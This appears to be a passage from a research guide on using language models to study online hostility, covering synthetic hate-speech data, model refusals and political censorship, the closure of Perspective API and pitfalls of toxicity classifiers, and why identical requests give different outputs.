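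Training on human-written insults gave a score of 0.481. With synthetic insults based on the same collection of polite sentences, scores ranged from 0.428 to 0.459, or 5% to 11% lower. When the generating models started from negative film reviews instead, scores fell to between 0.322 and 0.362. The change of subject matter could explain part of this larger drop, because the test sentences came from the first collection.

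Pletenev and colleagues attribute the losses to repetitive insults. One model's most common swear word appeared 15,413 times in its output, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the film-review sets contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, and still led to a score of only 0.338.

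Zhang and colleagues had more success. Three commercial models refused 96% to 100% of direct requests for hate speech, but the team eventually collected 791,000 texts about 34 identity groups from eight models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced selection of 67,000 texts raised its average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside test sets. Three of those sets consist of posts written by people, so the improvement was not confined to machine-written hate speech.

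The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Pletenev and colleagues replaced human examples with synthetic ones and lost accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues compared a model before and after the extra training. The improvement they found shows that synthetic hate speech can be useful, especially for groups with few real examples, but not that 67,000 synthetic posts are as good as 67,000 real ones.

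### Do open-weight models avoid the problem?

Running a model locally avoids the provider's filters but not the model's own refusal training, which varies greatly in strictness. Chu and colleagues tested models on nine ordinary tasks. The open-weight Qwen3 produced harmful output in an average of 3.9 of them, the second-highest figure among the models tested, while Llama 3, also open-weight, had the lowest.

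Some open-weight models also carry political restrictions. For *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts from censored tweets and from questions sensitive in China, adapting the questions to other countries. In their example, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused a question about China but answered a comparable one about France. A model might therefore refuse to argue one side of a simulated debate on Taiwan but argue both sides of one on French pensions.

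To separate political censorship from caution about harm, Yadav and colleagues also asked the models whether they could answer questions about each topic, without the provocative wording. They counted a refusal of this milder request as censorship. They tested seven models, six of them open-weight, and found censorship in most. The method is reasonable but imperfect, since a topic such as a terrorist attack can sound dangerous even in a neutral question.

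A developer can also remove material before the model learns it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, cutting hacking data from the training material before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks.

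A model trained to refuse may still have knowledge that a reworded prompt might bring out, but rewording can't bring out facts the model never learned. A safety researcher who measures how dangerous Kimi's hacking skills are would correctly find them reduced. A researcher who uses Kimi to simulate a skilled attacker would get a less capable one, with no refusal to reveal the difference. The reduction was only partial, however, and Kimi's 81% is still far above its predecessor's 33%.

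People also publish open-weight models with the refusal training removed, but the Voat and detoxification studies show that these models can still put hostility in the wrong places and repeat a narrow range of insults.

### Base models and training on real discussions

Developers first train a model to continue text, much of it from the internet, and then train it to follow instructions, please users and decline some requests. The model after the first stage is called a base model. Many developers publish its weights alongside those of the finished model, so researchers who work locally can use a version that hasn't been trained to please users or decline requests. Commercial services rarely offer base models.

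*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and finished models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, and over 20 rounds the buyer learns how far to trust the seller. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to "yes" or "no" with the person's choice. Base models predicted those choices better than their finished counterparts in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

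The result reversed for simpler decisions. Finished models won by about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues explain that later training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of or that textbooks recommend. This improves predictions when people behave that way, but worsens them when people bluff or retaliate. Online quarrels are more like the longer games, although predicting a yes or no is much easier than writing a convincing insult.

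Research on opinions and conversation suggests the same. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models simulate people more accurately on questions where people disagree, and finished models on questions where they agree. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of model wrote the next message in real conversations. The base models' messages were more varied and closer to what people write, but sometimes went off topic. The best results came from having the base model write several candidates and the finished model choose one without rewriting it. In a hostile conversation, the finished model might choose the politest candidate, so a researcher would need to check its choices.

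A classifier can usually tell even base models' imitations from human writing. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate individual users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real replies. When the models' prompts included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Better prompts lowered its accuracy to between 75% and 85% for most base models, which remained the hardest to detect. Toxicity was among the strongest clues for nearly all the models, but the analysis does not show whether the imitations were too mild or too harsh.

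Fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on real discussions, had mixed results in Pagan and colleagues' tests. It helped several finished models but made some base models easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt was more dependable, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) is more favourable to fine-tuning. It found that training a finished model on human behaviour made it more human-like, while training the same model on people's preferences could make it less so. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a similar success with Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. These experiments were not about abuse, so the gain may not carry over to hostile discussion.

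A base model with real examples in the prompt is a sensible starting point for a study of heated argument. The team should set aside some real discussions and compare them with the simulated ones, treating opening posts and replies separately.

### Approved access

Some providers loosen their restrictions for customers they have checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is open to security professionals who verify their identity and to organisations that apply. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which began in April 2026, accepts professionals who look for vulnerabilities or who have permission to attack systems to test them. Both programmes serve computer security, so they offer little to a sociologist who needs a model to write as an abusive forum member.

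General research programmes mostly provide funding. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment. These credits do not by themselves turn off a filter or undo a model's training to refuse.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that company programmes cannot replace independent access, partly because the company chooses whom to admit. They asked developers to commit to taking no legal action against good-faith safety research and to protecting such researchers from account suspension. Universities or other independent bodies, rather than the company, could decide who qualifies.

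Changing copyright law would solve only part of the problem. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that many of the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. A safe harbour would deal with account suspensions, but it would not make the model any better at writing abuse. It was also designed for people who test AI systems, so it might not cover a study that only uses a model to write abusive text.

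### The case for restriction, and the researcher's duties

Providers cannot tell researchers from harassers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that language models make hateful content easy to produce at scale and in many styles. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* points out that a model that imitates people well is also better at impersonating and manipulating them. Developers cannot recall published weights, so Moonshot could limit Kimi's hacking skills only before release.

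Refusals limit research less than they seem to, because many studies can use existing collections of real posts and some can use milder text. A team that needs new hostile text can often generate it with a local model, but then no provider checks the output, and the researchers and their ethics board are responsible for it.

Some material should not be generated even for research. Chu and colleagues excluded sexual content involving children from their tests, and generating it is a crime in many countries. They also used an invented ethnic group in tasks that called for posts about an ethnic group, which avoids producing new abuse of a real one. Invented groups work for testing whether a model will comply, but they are of little use for training a detector to recognise hatred of real groups.

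People still have to read some of the output to check its quality, so the team should warn them about the content, limit their hours and let them stop. If participants in an experiment will see false or abusive messages, they need to consent beforehand and be told afterwards which claims were false. A simulated forum should have no connection to a real platform, where an automated account could insult real people.

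Other researchers need the generated text to check a study, but publishing a large labelled collection of hate speech could also help someone write posts that evade a detector. *HumanLLM* (2026) trains models to imitate human psychology, including antagonism and susceptibility to persuasion. It released its data and models and recommends safety training and monitoring for any use outside research, but nobody can enforce that advice once the files are public. A team with more dangerous material could publish its analysis code and trained detector, and share the text only with researchers who agree to conditions on its use.

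## What goes wrong when a commercial classifier is the measuring instrument?

For almost ten years, researchers who wanted to score text for toxicity from 0 to 1 usually used Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It opened in 2017 and closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun a study that depends on Perspective scores, but many of these studies had problems long before.

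### How one free tool became the standard

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service and sorted them by purpose.

| What the papers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used it as a baseline in tests of toxicity and hate-speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluated language models | 61 |
| Measured online discussion | 50 |
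| Filtered training data | 29 |
| Criticised the service itself | 18 |

Perspective's errors matter most in the 140 papers that evaluated models, measured discussion or filtered data, because they directly affect the results. The papers that used Perspective as a baseline tested it alongside other classifiers, so its errors were part of what they measured. The survey is also far from complete, since *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mention the service.

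Perspective was attractive in large part because it was free. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of 40 cents per thousand requests for Microsoft's competing service, so scoring two million comments with it would have cost $800. Perspective also answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Google's name and an early collaboration with Wikimedia gave it credibility, and Jigsaw published more about its model than competitors did about theirs.

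Once major benchmarks had adopted Perspective, researchers used it so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. They continued to use it after news of the closure. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to grade seven models, partly for its "established credibility", while acknowledging evidence of bias. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score posts from the 2024 US election in a paper dated May 2026, three months after Jigsaw stopped considering requests for higher usage limits.

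### What the score measures

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The evidence that such comments drive people away is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced their time on the platform, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations drew more replies than others. These findings suggest that a comment's effect depends on the reader, which a score computed from the text alone cannot capture. They do not refute the definition, since someone can stay to watch a quarrel without joining in.

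The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The people who labelled Jigsaw's training data could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, and the model learned from their labels. For example, "That's a dumb idea, but go on" is rude but invites the other person to continue, so it counts as toxic under the labelling rule but not under the definition.

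Researchers then extended the use of the score to hate speech and political incivility. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group. It can be polite, and a lot of swearing attacks nobody. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets from the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal, two thirds of the tweets Perspective flagged would be civil, and it would miss two thirds of the uncivil ones. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had also found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

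This casts some doubt on published trends. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that relied on Perspective. A classifier that makes the same errors every year can still detect a rise, so a low F1 score does not overturn the trend. But the size of the rise is uncertain, and the trend would be in doubt if the errors changed along with politicians' topics and vocabulary.

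Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. A slur gets the same score from a stranger as from a friend who uses it affectionately, and a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it may score as toxic. In Jigsaw's early tests, even the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition on the problem. Later studies still found that the service flagged too many posts about gay and transgender people and too much African-American English.

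Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention. A 280-character tweet fits within that limit, but a 1,500-character forum post that turns abusive at the end is scored only on its polite opening. A team comparing the forum with Twitter could therefore underestimate the forum's toxicity.

### Turning scores into labels

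When a classifier is calibrated, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the texts with that score are toxic. Perspective's scores have no such meaning on real data, because Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose the scores were accurate on that collection, and that toxic and harmless posts on a real forum resemble those in it. If a share $\pi$ of the forum's posts is toxic, the probability that a post with score $s$ is toxic becomes

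$$P = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 2% of posts are toxic, the probability that a post with a score of 0.7 is toxic is 0.014/(0.014 + 0.294), or 4.5%. If 10% are toxic, the probability is 21%. So neither the average score nor the share of posts above 0.7 measures how much of the forum is toxic.

Researchers still have to choose a threshold for the scores. According to Nogara and colleagues, most use one between 0.5 and 0.7, though one study of insults on YouTube used 0.9. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice. One of its test sets, ToxiGen, contains machine-written hate that mostly avoids slurs. Given a random hateful text and a random harmless one from this set, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 83% of the time. Yet it classified only 62% of the texts correctly, when guessing would get 50%, because 75% of the hateful texts scored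 below the threshold. It wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. A team can find a suitable threshold by labelling a few hundred of its own texts by hand, but one that works on one collection may fail on the next.

### When the provider retrains the model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without announcing it, and researchers could not request an earlier version. In an invented example of how retraining affects a study with a fixed threshold, two versions of a classifier score the same six comments.

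| Comment | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| E | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average score falls from 0.53 to 0.47, but at a threshold of 0.5 the number of comments classified as toxic halves, from four to two, because C and D had scored just above 0.5. A team that scored one year's comments with the old version and the next year's with the new one could report that toxicity had halved when it had not changed.

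Perspective's scores also changed for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them with abuse. The collection's creators scored it with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored it in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the number of prompts classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, although the counts work out at 46%. Only 232 prompts had changed from harmless to toxic.

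The newer version was probably the better classifier. Many of the prompts that lost the toxic label contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", and some of the largest drops in score were for foreign names and technical terms like "Bitcoin". The largest increases were for prompts with slurs. Retraining corrected some of the errors critics had complained about, but it also meant that new scores could not be compared with old ones.

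Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models on many tests. The share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change could move it 12 places because many models had nearly equal shares. The top-ranked models, which had the least toxic output, were hardly affected.

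Methods for making models less toxic are harder to compare fairly. One of them, UDDIA, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, but the same texts scored 23.6% a few months later. Researchers often copy competitors' figures from earlier papers, so a new method can seem to beat an old one only because it was scored with a more lenient version of Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore all the texts in a comparison together. They also suggested that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect changes in the classifier. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a test of Hindi hate-speech detection, reported that it used Perspective in December 2021 with a threshold of 50%. From January 2027, such records will still show which results are comparable, but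 researchers will no longer be able to fix a comparison by rescoring the texts.

### Why German looked more toxic

Scores from different countries are not comparable if the classifier treats their languages differently, even when all the text is scored on the same day. Nogara and colleagues ran Perspective on random tweets from European countries, tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and summaries of Wikipedia articles. German text scored higher than text in the other European languages they tested.

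To check whether German speakers were just ruder, Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 German vaccine tweets into English and scored both versions. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation, and at a threshold of 0.7 a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German. Machine translation may tone down insults, but Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation. Tweets originally written in Italian also scored higher in German than in English. Together these checks make a strong case that the classifier caused the gap.

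A few exact values made up more than 10% of all German scores, which also suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues could not trace the cause from outside. They mention a study that found German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. That difference may come partly from the classifier. Their own scores date from 2022 and 2023, so later versions of the classifier may behave differently.

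Classifiers can also miss abuse. In a test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A study comparing Indian forums in the two languages could therefore underestimate abuse in the Hindi one.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Some developers remove toxic text from a model's training data. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective for this, and researchers then used Perspective to measure how toxic the finished models were. Any abuse the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the classifier misses it again in the model's output.

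Suppose Perspective catches open abuse, misses abuse in coded language, and wrongly flags some harmless African-American English. A team trains one model on unfiltered text and another on text that Perspective has filtered, then collects 1,000 outputs from each.

| Outputs per 1,000 | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Open abuse, flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Coded abuse, missed | 50 | 50 |
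| Harmless dialect, wrongly flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Toxic according to Perspective | 90 | 15 |
| Actually toxic | 100 | 60 |

Perspective's figures show an 83% reduction, but the real reduction is 40%. Part of the apparent reduction occurs because the model stopped writing in a dialect, which is a loss for people who speak it.

The same thing happens when researchers train a classifier on Perspective's labels and then test it against Perspective. A high score shows that the new classifier imitates Perspective, including its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues document many such uses but have not measured how much the circularity distorts results, and they acknowledge that their evidence on this point is qualitative. A team can avoid the problem by having people, or an unrelated classifier, grade a sample of the outputs.

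### The case for Perspective

Despite its faults, Perspective often did better than the alternatives. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and the researchers compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with open hate-speech classifiers and two small general models.

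They used average precision, which is high when the tweets a classifier scores highest are hateful. A random ordering would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets, which was below 2% everywhere. These are the results for some of the samples, in per cent.

| Sample | Perspective | Best open classifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| French | 37.7 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
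| Spanish | 34.1 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| German | 18.8 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Arabic | 10.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| India | 42.9 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Nigeria | 8.6 | 30.9 | 2.6 |

Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's lead to Jigsaw's focus on real-world performance, whereas academic classifiers are trained on datasets that differ from ordinary social media. Even in German, Perspective nearly matched the best open classifier. This is compatible with Nogara and colleagues' findings, since a tool can rank German posts roughly correctly while scoring all of them too high. The Nigerian result shows how well a classifier built for one country can do, though its developers' definition of hate was close to the one used in the test.

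All the figures are low in absolute terms, and some are uncertain because hateful tweets were rare, with between 31 and 430 in each sample. The general models were small ones from 2024, tested with a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be just as flawed, but with less public evidence of it.

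### What could replace it

Other commercial services are the easiest replacement. In an audit published in 2025, Hartmann and colleagues reported tests of five of them, run in 2024 on four collections of texts, each half hateful or toxic and half harmless. The table gives the percentage of texts that each service classified correctly.

| Service | ToxiGen (hate mostly without slurs) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implied stereotypes) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | Civil Comments (long, explicit) |
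|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 70.4 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 92.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Perspective | 61.6 | 60.1 | 70.6 | 87.8 |
| Google Natural Language | 62.7 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| Microsoft Azure | 59.8 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 75.8 |

Amazon's service did at least as well as Perspective on all four, within half a percentage point, and OpenAI's beat it on three. Every service had trouble with hate that uses no slurs. An overall figure can also hide serious bias. Google Natural Language flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

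Researchers who use a more accurate commercial service still depend on its provider. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and has 13 fixed categories. Researchers call it by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Studies already rely on the service. Chu and colleagues, for example, used it to count harmful output in translations and summaries.

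Downloadable classifiers solve the version problem, because a team can keep the file. The most widely used is Detoxify, which covers seven languages. It was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. That helps a team continuing an old series of measurements but is a drawback for one that wants to measure hate speech. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Training a classifier on the material under study may not improve results much. Nogara and colleagues report that one team did this for German Telegram messages and reached an F1 score of 54.8%, compared with 53.5% for Perspective.

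Open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a written policy that the researcher supplies in the prompt. A political scientist could define incivility as personal insults between politicians and exclude harsh criticism of policy. In principle, that addresses the mismatch behind the poor results on congressional tweets. The policy text becomes part of the instrument. Changing a sentence in it can change how posts are classified, just as retraining does, so researchers need to save and publish the exact wording.

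General language models can also act as judges. They let researchers define the category just as freely, and they are more likely to use the earlier messages in a conversation. But closed models can refuse to label some items, as GPT-5 did for 22% of one test set, and providers can change the models. Larger models may well outperform the small ones tested in HateDay, but a team should check this on its own posts.

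| Replacement | Evidence on accuracy | Version | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial moderation service | 60% to 92% in the 2024 tests, depending on service and material | The provider can change it | Very little |
| Downloadable classifier | Mostly below Perspective on random tweets, better in Nigeria | Fixed by the file | The weights, and sometimes the training data |
| Open-weight safety model | Depends on the written policy | Fixed by the file and the saved policy | The weights and the policy |
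| General model as judge | Small 2024 models did poorly on random tweets | Fixed only if the weights are open | The prompt, and the weights if open |

Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, and human labels wherever possible. They judged the replacements by their documentation, without running a comparative test. Their advice is sound for a study that others should be able to check, provided the team labels a sample by hand, sets the threshold on one part of it and measures accuracy on the rest. If a commercial service proves much more accurate on that sample, the team has to weigh the gain against the risk of losing access to the service.

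### What the archive preserves, and what a successor needs

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective and released the scores for about 5.9 million texts. The archive contains six scores for each text, including insult, threat and identity attack, along with the date of the request. It does not include the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

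A team can run a new classifier on the texts whose Perspective scores are archived and see where the two disagree, which helps in interpreting older studies. Researchers cannot use the archive to score new posts or recover the scores of earlier versions. A paper from 2020 used a different model from the one that produced the archived scores between May and August 2026. Because the service gives no version number, researchers also cannot rule out that Jigsaw updated the model during those months.

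Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Input about the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
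| Languages | Separate accuracy figures for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no controlling company, and no grading of models built from the tool's own labels |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and published corrections |
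| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions |

Hartmann and colleagues think no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. A tool that takes the speaker and the conversation into account needs personal data about people who may be targets of abuse, and publishing details about annotators exposes them too. Funding is the other obstacle, because research grants usually end long before a classifier stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost, but they cite Dynabench as a precedent, a testing platform that Meta started and handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. They ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines so that others can study the tool after the service ends.

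### What a frozen classifier cannot fix

A local classifier lets researchers control when the instrument changes, but language still changes. People invent new slurs, reclaim old ones and adopt code words to get past moderators. Nogara and colleagues cite a study in which adding well-known antisemitic codes to German messages sharply lowered their Perspective scores. A frozen classifier can't be trained on codes that spread after it was built.

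A frozen classifier can create a false trend when language changes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts on a forum are hateful every year, and a classifier frozen in 2026 catches 80 of them. By 2029 half of the hateful posts use new expressions, and the classifier catches only 20% of those. It now finds 40 posts with old expressions and 10 with new ones, so the measured share of hateful posts falls from 8% to 5% while the actual share stays at 10%. If the classifier were a commercial service that was silently retrained, the researcher could not tell whether the forum or the classifier had changed. With a frozen classifier, the researcher knows that the classifier is the same, but its accuracy still declines.

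A team using a frozen classifier can label a fresh random sample by hand each year to check how many hateful posts the classifier misses. When it misses too many, the team can train a new version, keep the old one, and run both on the same posts from several years. The difference between their results shows how much of a trend comes from switching classifiers. Freezing a classifier preserves any bias it started with, such as higher scores for German text.

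## Why can the same request with the same seed give different answers?

Long answers to identical requests often differ, even when the model file is the same and the seed is fixed or the temperature is 0. The differences begin because a computer rounds after nearly every addition, so its result depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

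### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer using this format would store 1,250.

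Ordinary programs keep about 16 digits and run into the same problem with larger numbers. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, gives 0 because 16 digits are too few to record the added 0.1. Moving the brackets to get 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) changes the answer to 0.1. Less extreme numbers cause smaller errors. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct total of 0.

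Language models usually compute with far fewer digits, which saves memory and time. A common format, bfloat16, uses 16 bits per number. Between 8 and 16, it can store only multiples of 0.0625, such as 12, 12.0625 and 12.125. A model computes each token's score from long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the score by one or more of these steps.

### The common explanation

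A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, does thousands of calculations in parallel. The usual explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that these calculations finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding varies at random.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though the threads run in parallel. Some GPU routines add results in the order they arrive, but those used to generate text normally combine them in a fixed order.

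A later test on whole models supports this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone through a model twice, and no token changed in any valid run. Tokens did change when they ran the same texts in batches.

### How other people's requests change the result

A GPU can process many requests in little more time than one, so a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum for one request. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Both methods are deterministic, but they can round differently.

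Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,012.

| Batch | Additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large: one core does the whole sum | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so do the next two additions | 1,000 |
| Small: two cores do half each | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010 | 1,010 |

Serving software with standard settings therefore usually lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's result can depend on the other requests in its batch. No text passes between users' requests, and the server would give exactly the same answers if exactly the same requests arrived in the same batches. But a researcher can't control what other customers send, so identical requests can get different answers on a quiet night and a busy afternoon. Ordinary processors have the same problem because their software also adapts to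 batch size.

The order of addition can also depend on how the server divides up a request. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, which groups the additions differently from processing the whole prompt at once.

A test can miss this effect because it may appear only at some text lengths and batch sizes. With one small Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences for texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions, but batches of 32 made no difference. A team that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its set-up was exactly repeatable.

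### From a rounding error to a different text

At temperature 0, a rounding error matters only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Suppose token A scores 12.0625 and token B scores 12. If adding the numbers in a different order lowers A by one rounding step and raises B by one, the program picks B. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led "know" 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

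More precise number formats make such swaps rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three formats on the same model, checking 32,640 positions alone and in batches of 32.

| Number format | Smallest change in the gap between the top two scores | Top tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0625 | 320 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.000001 | 0 |

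With a fixed seed and a temperature above 0, the random draw stays the same, but rounding differences change the token probabilities it is compared with. If token A's probability falls from 0.5005 to 0.5003, a draw of 0.5004 selects token B instead of A. A shift this small changes the token for only one draw in 5,000, but shifts can be much larger.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten exam questions 50 times each, alongside other randomly chosen questions, to measure where token probabilities shift most. They used four open-weight models and four types of GPU. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the difference comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities.

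When only two tokens compete, a small change in one token's score changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times the change in score. This product is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Here is the effect of raising one score by a single bfloat16 step of 0.0625.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.210 | 1.0 |
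| 0.50 | 0.516 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.9906 | 0.06 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use these probabilities to estimate, from a single run, the risk that answers will change. For example, a team labelling posts could check by hand every post whose chosen label had a probability below 0.8. The variations were similar for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but all the tests used English questions, bfloat16 and a single GPU.

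The length of the answer matters as well. If each token has a chance $p$ of changing, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

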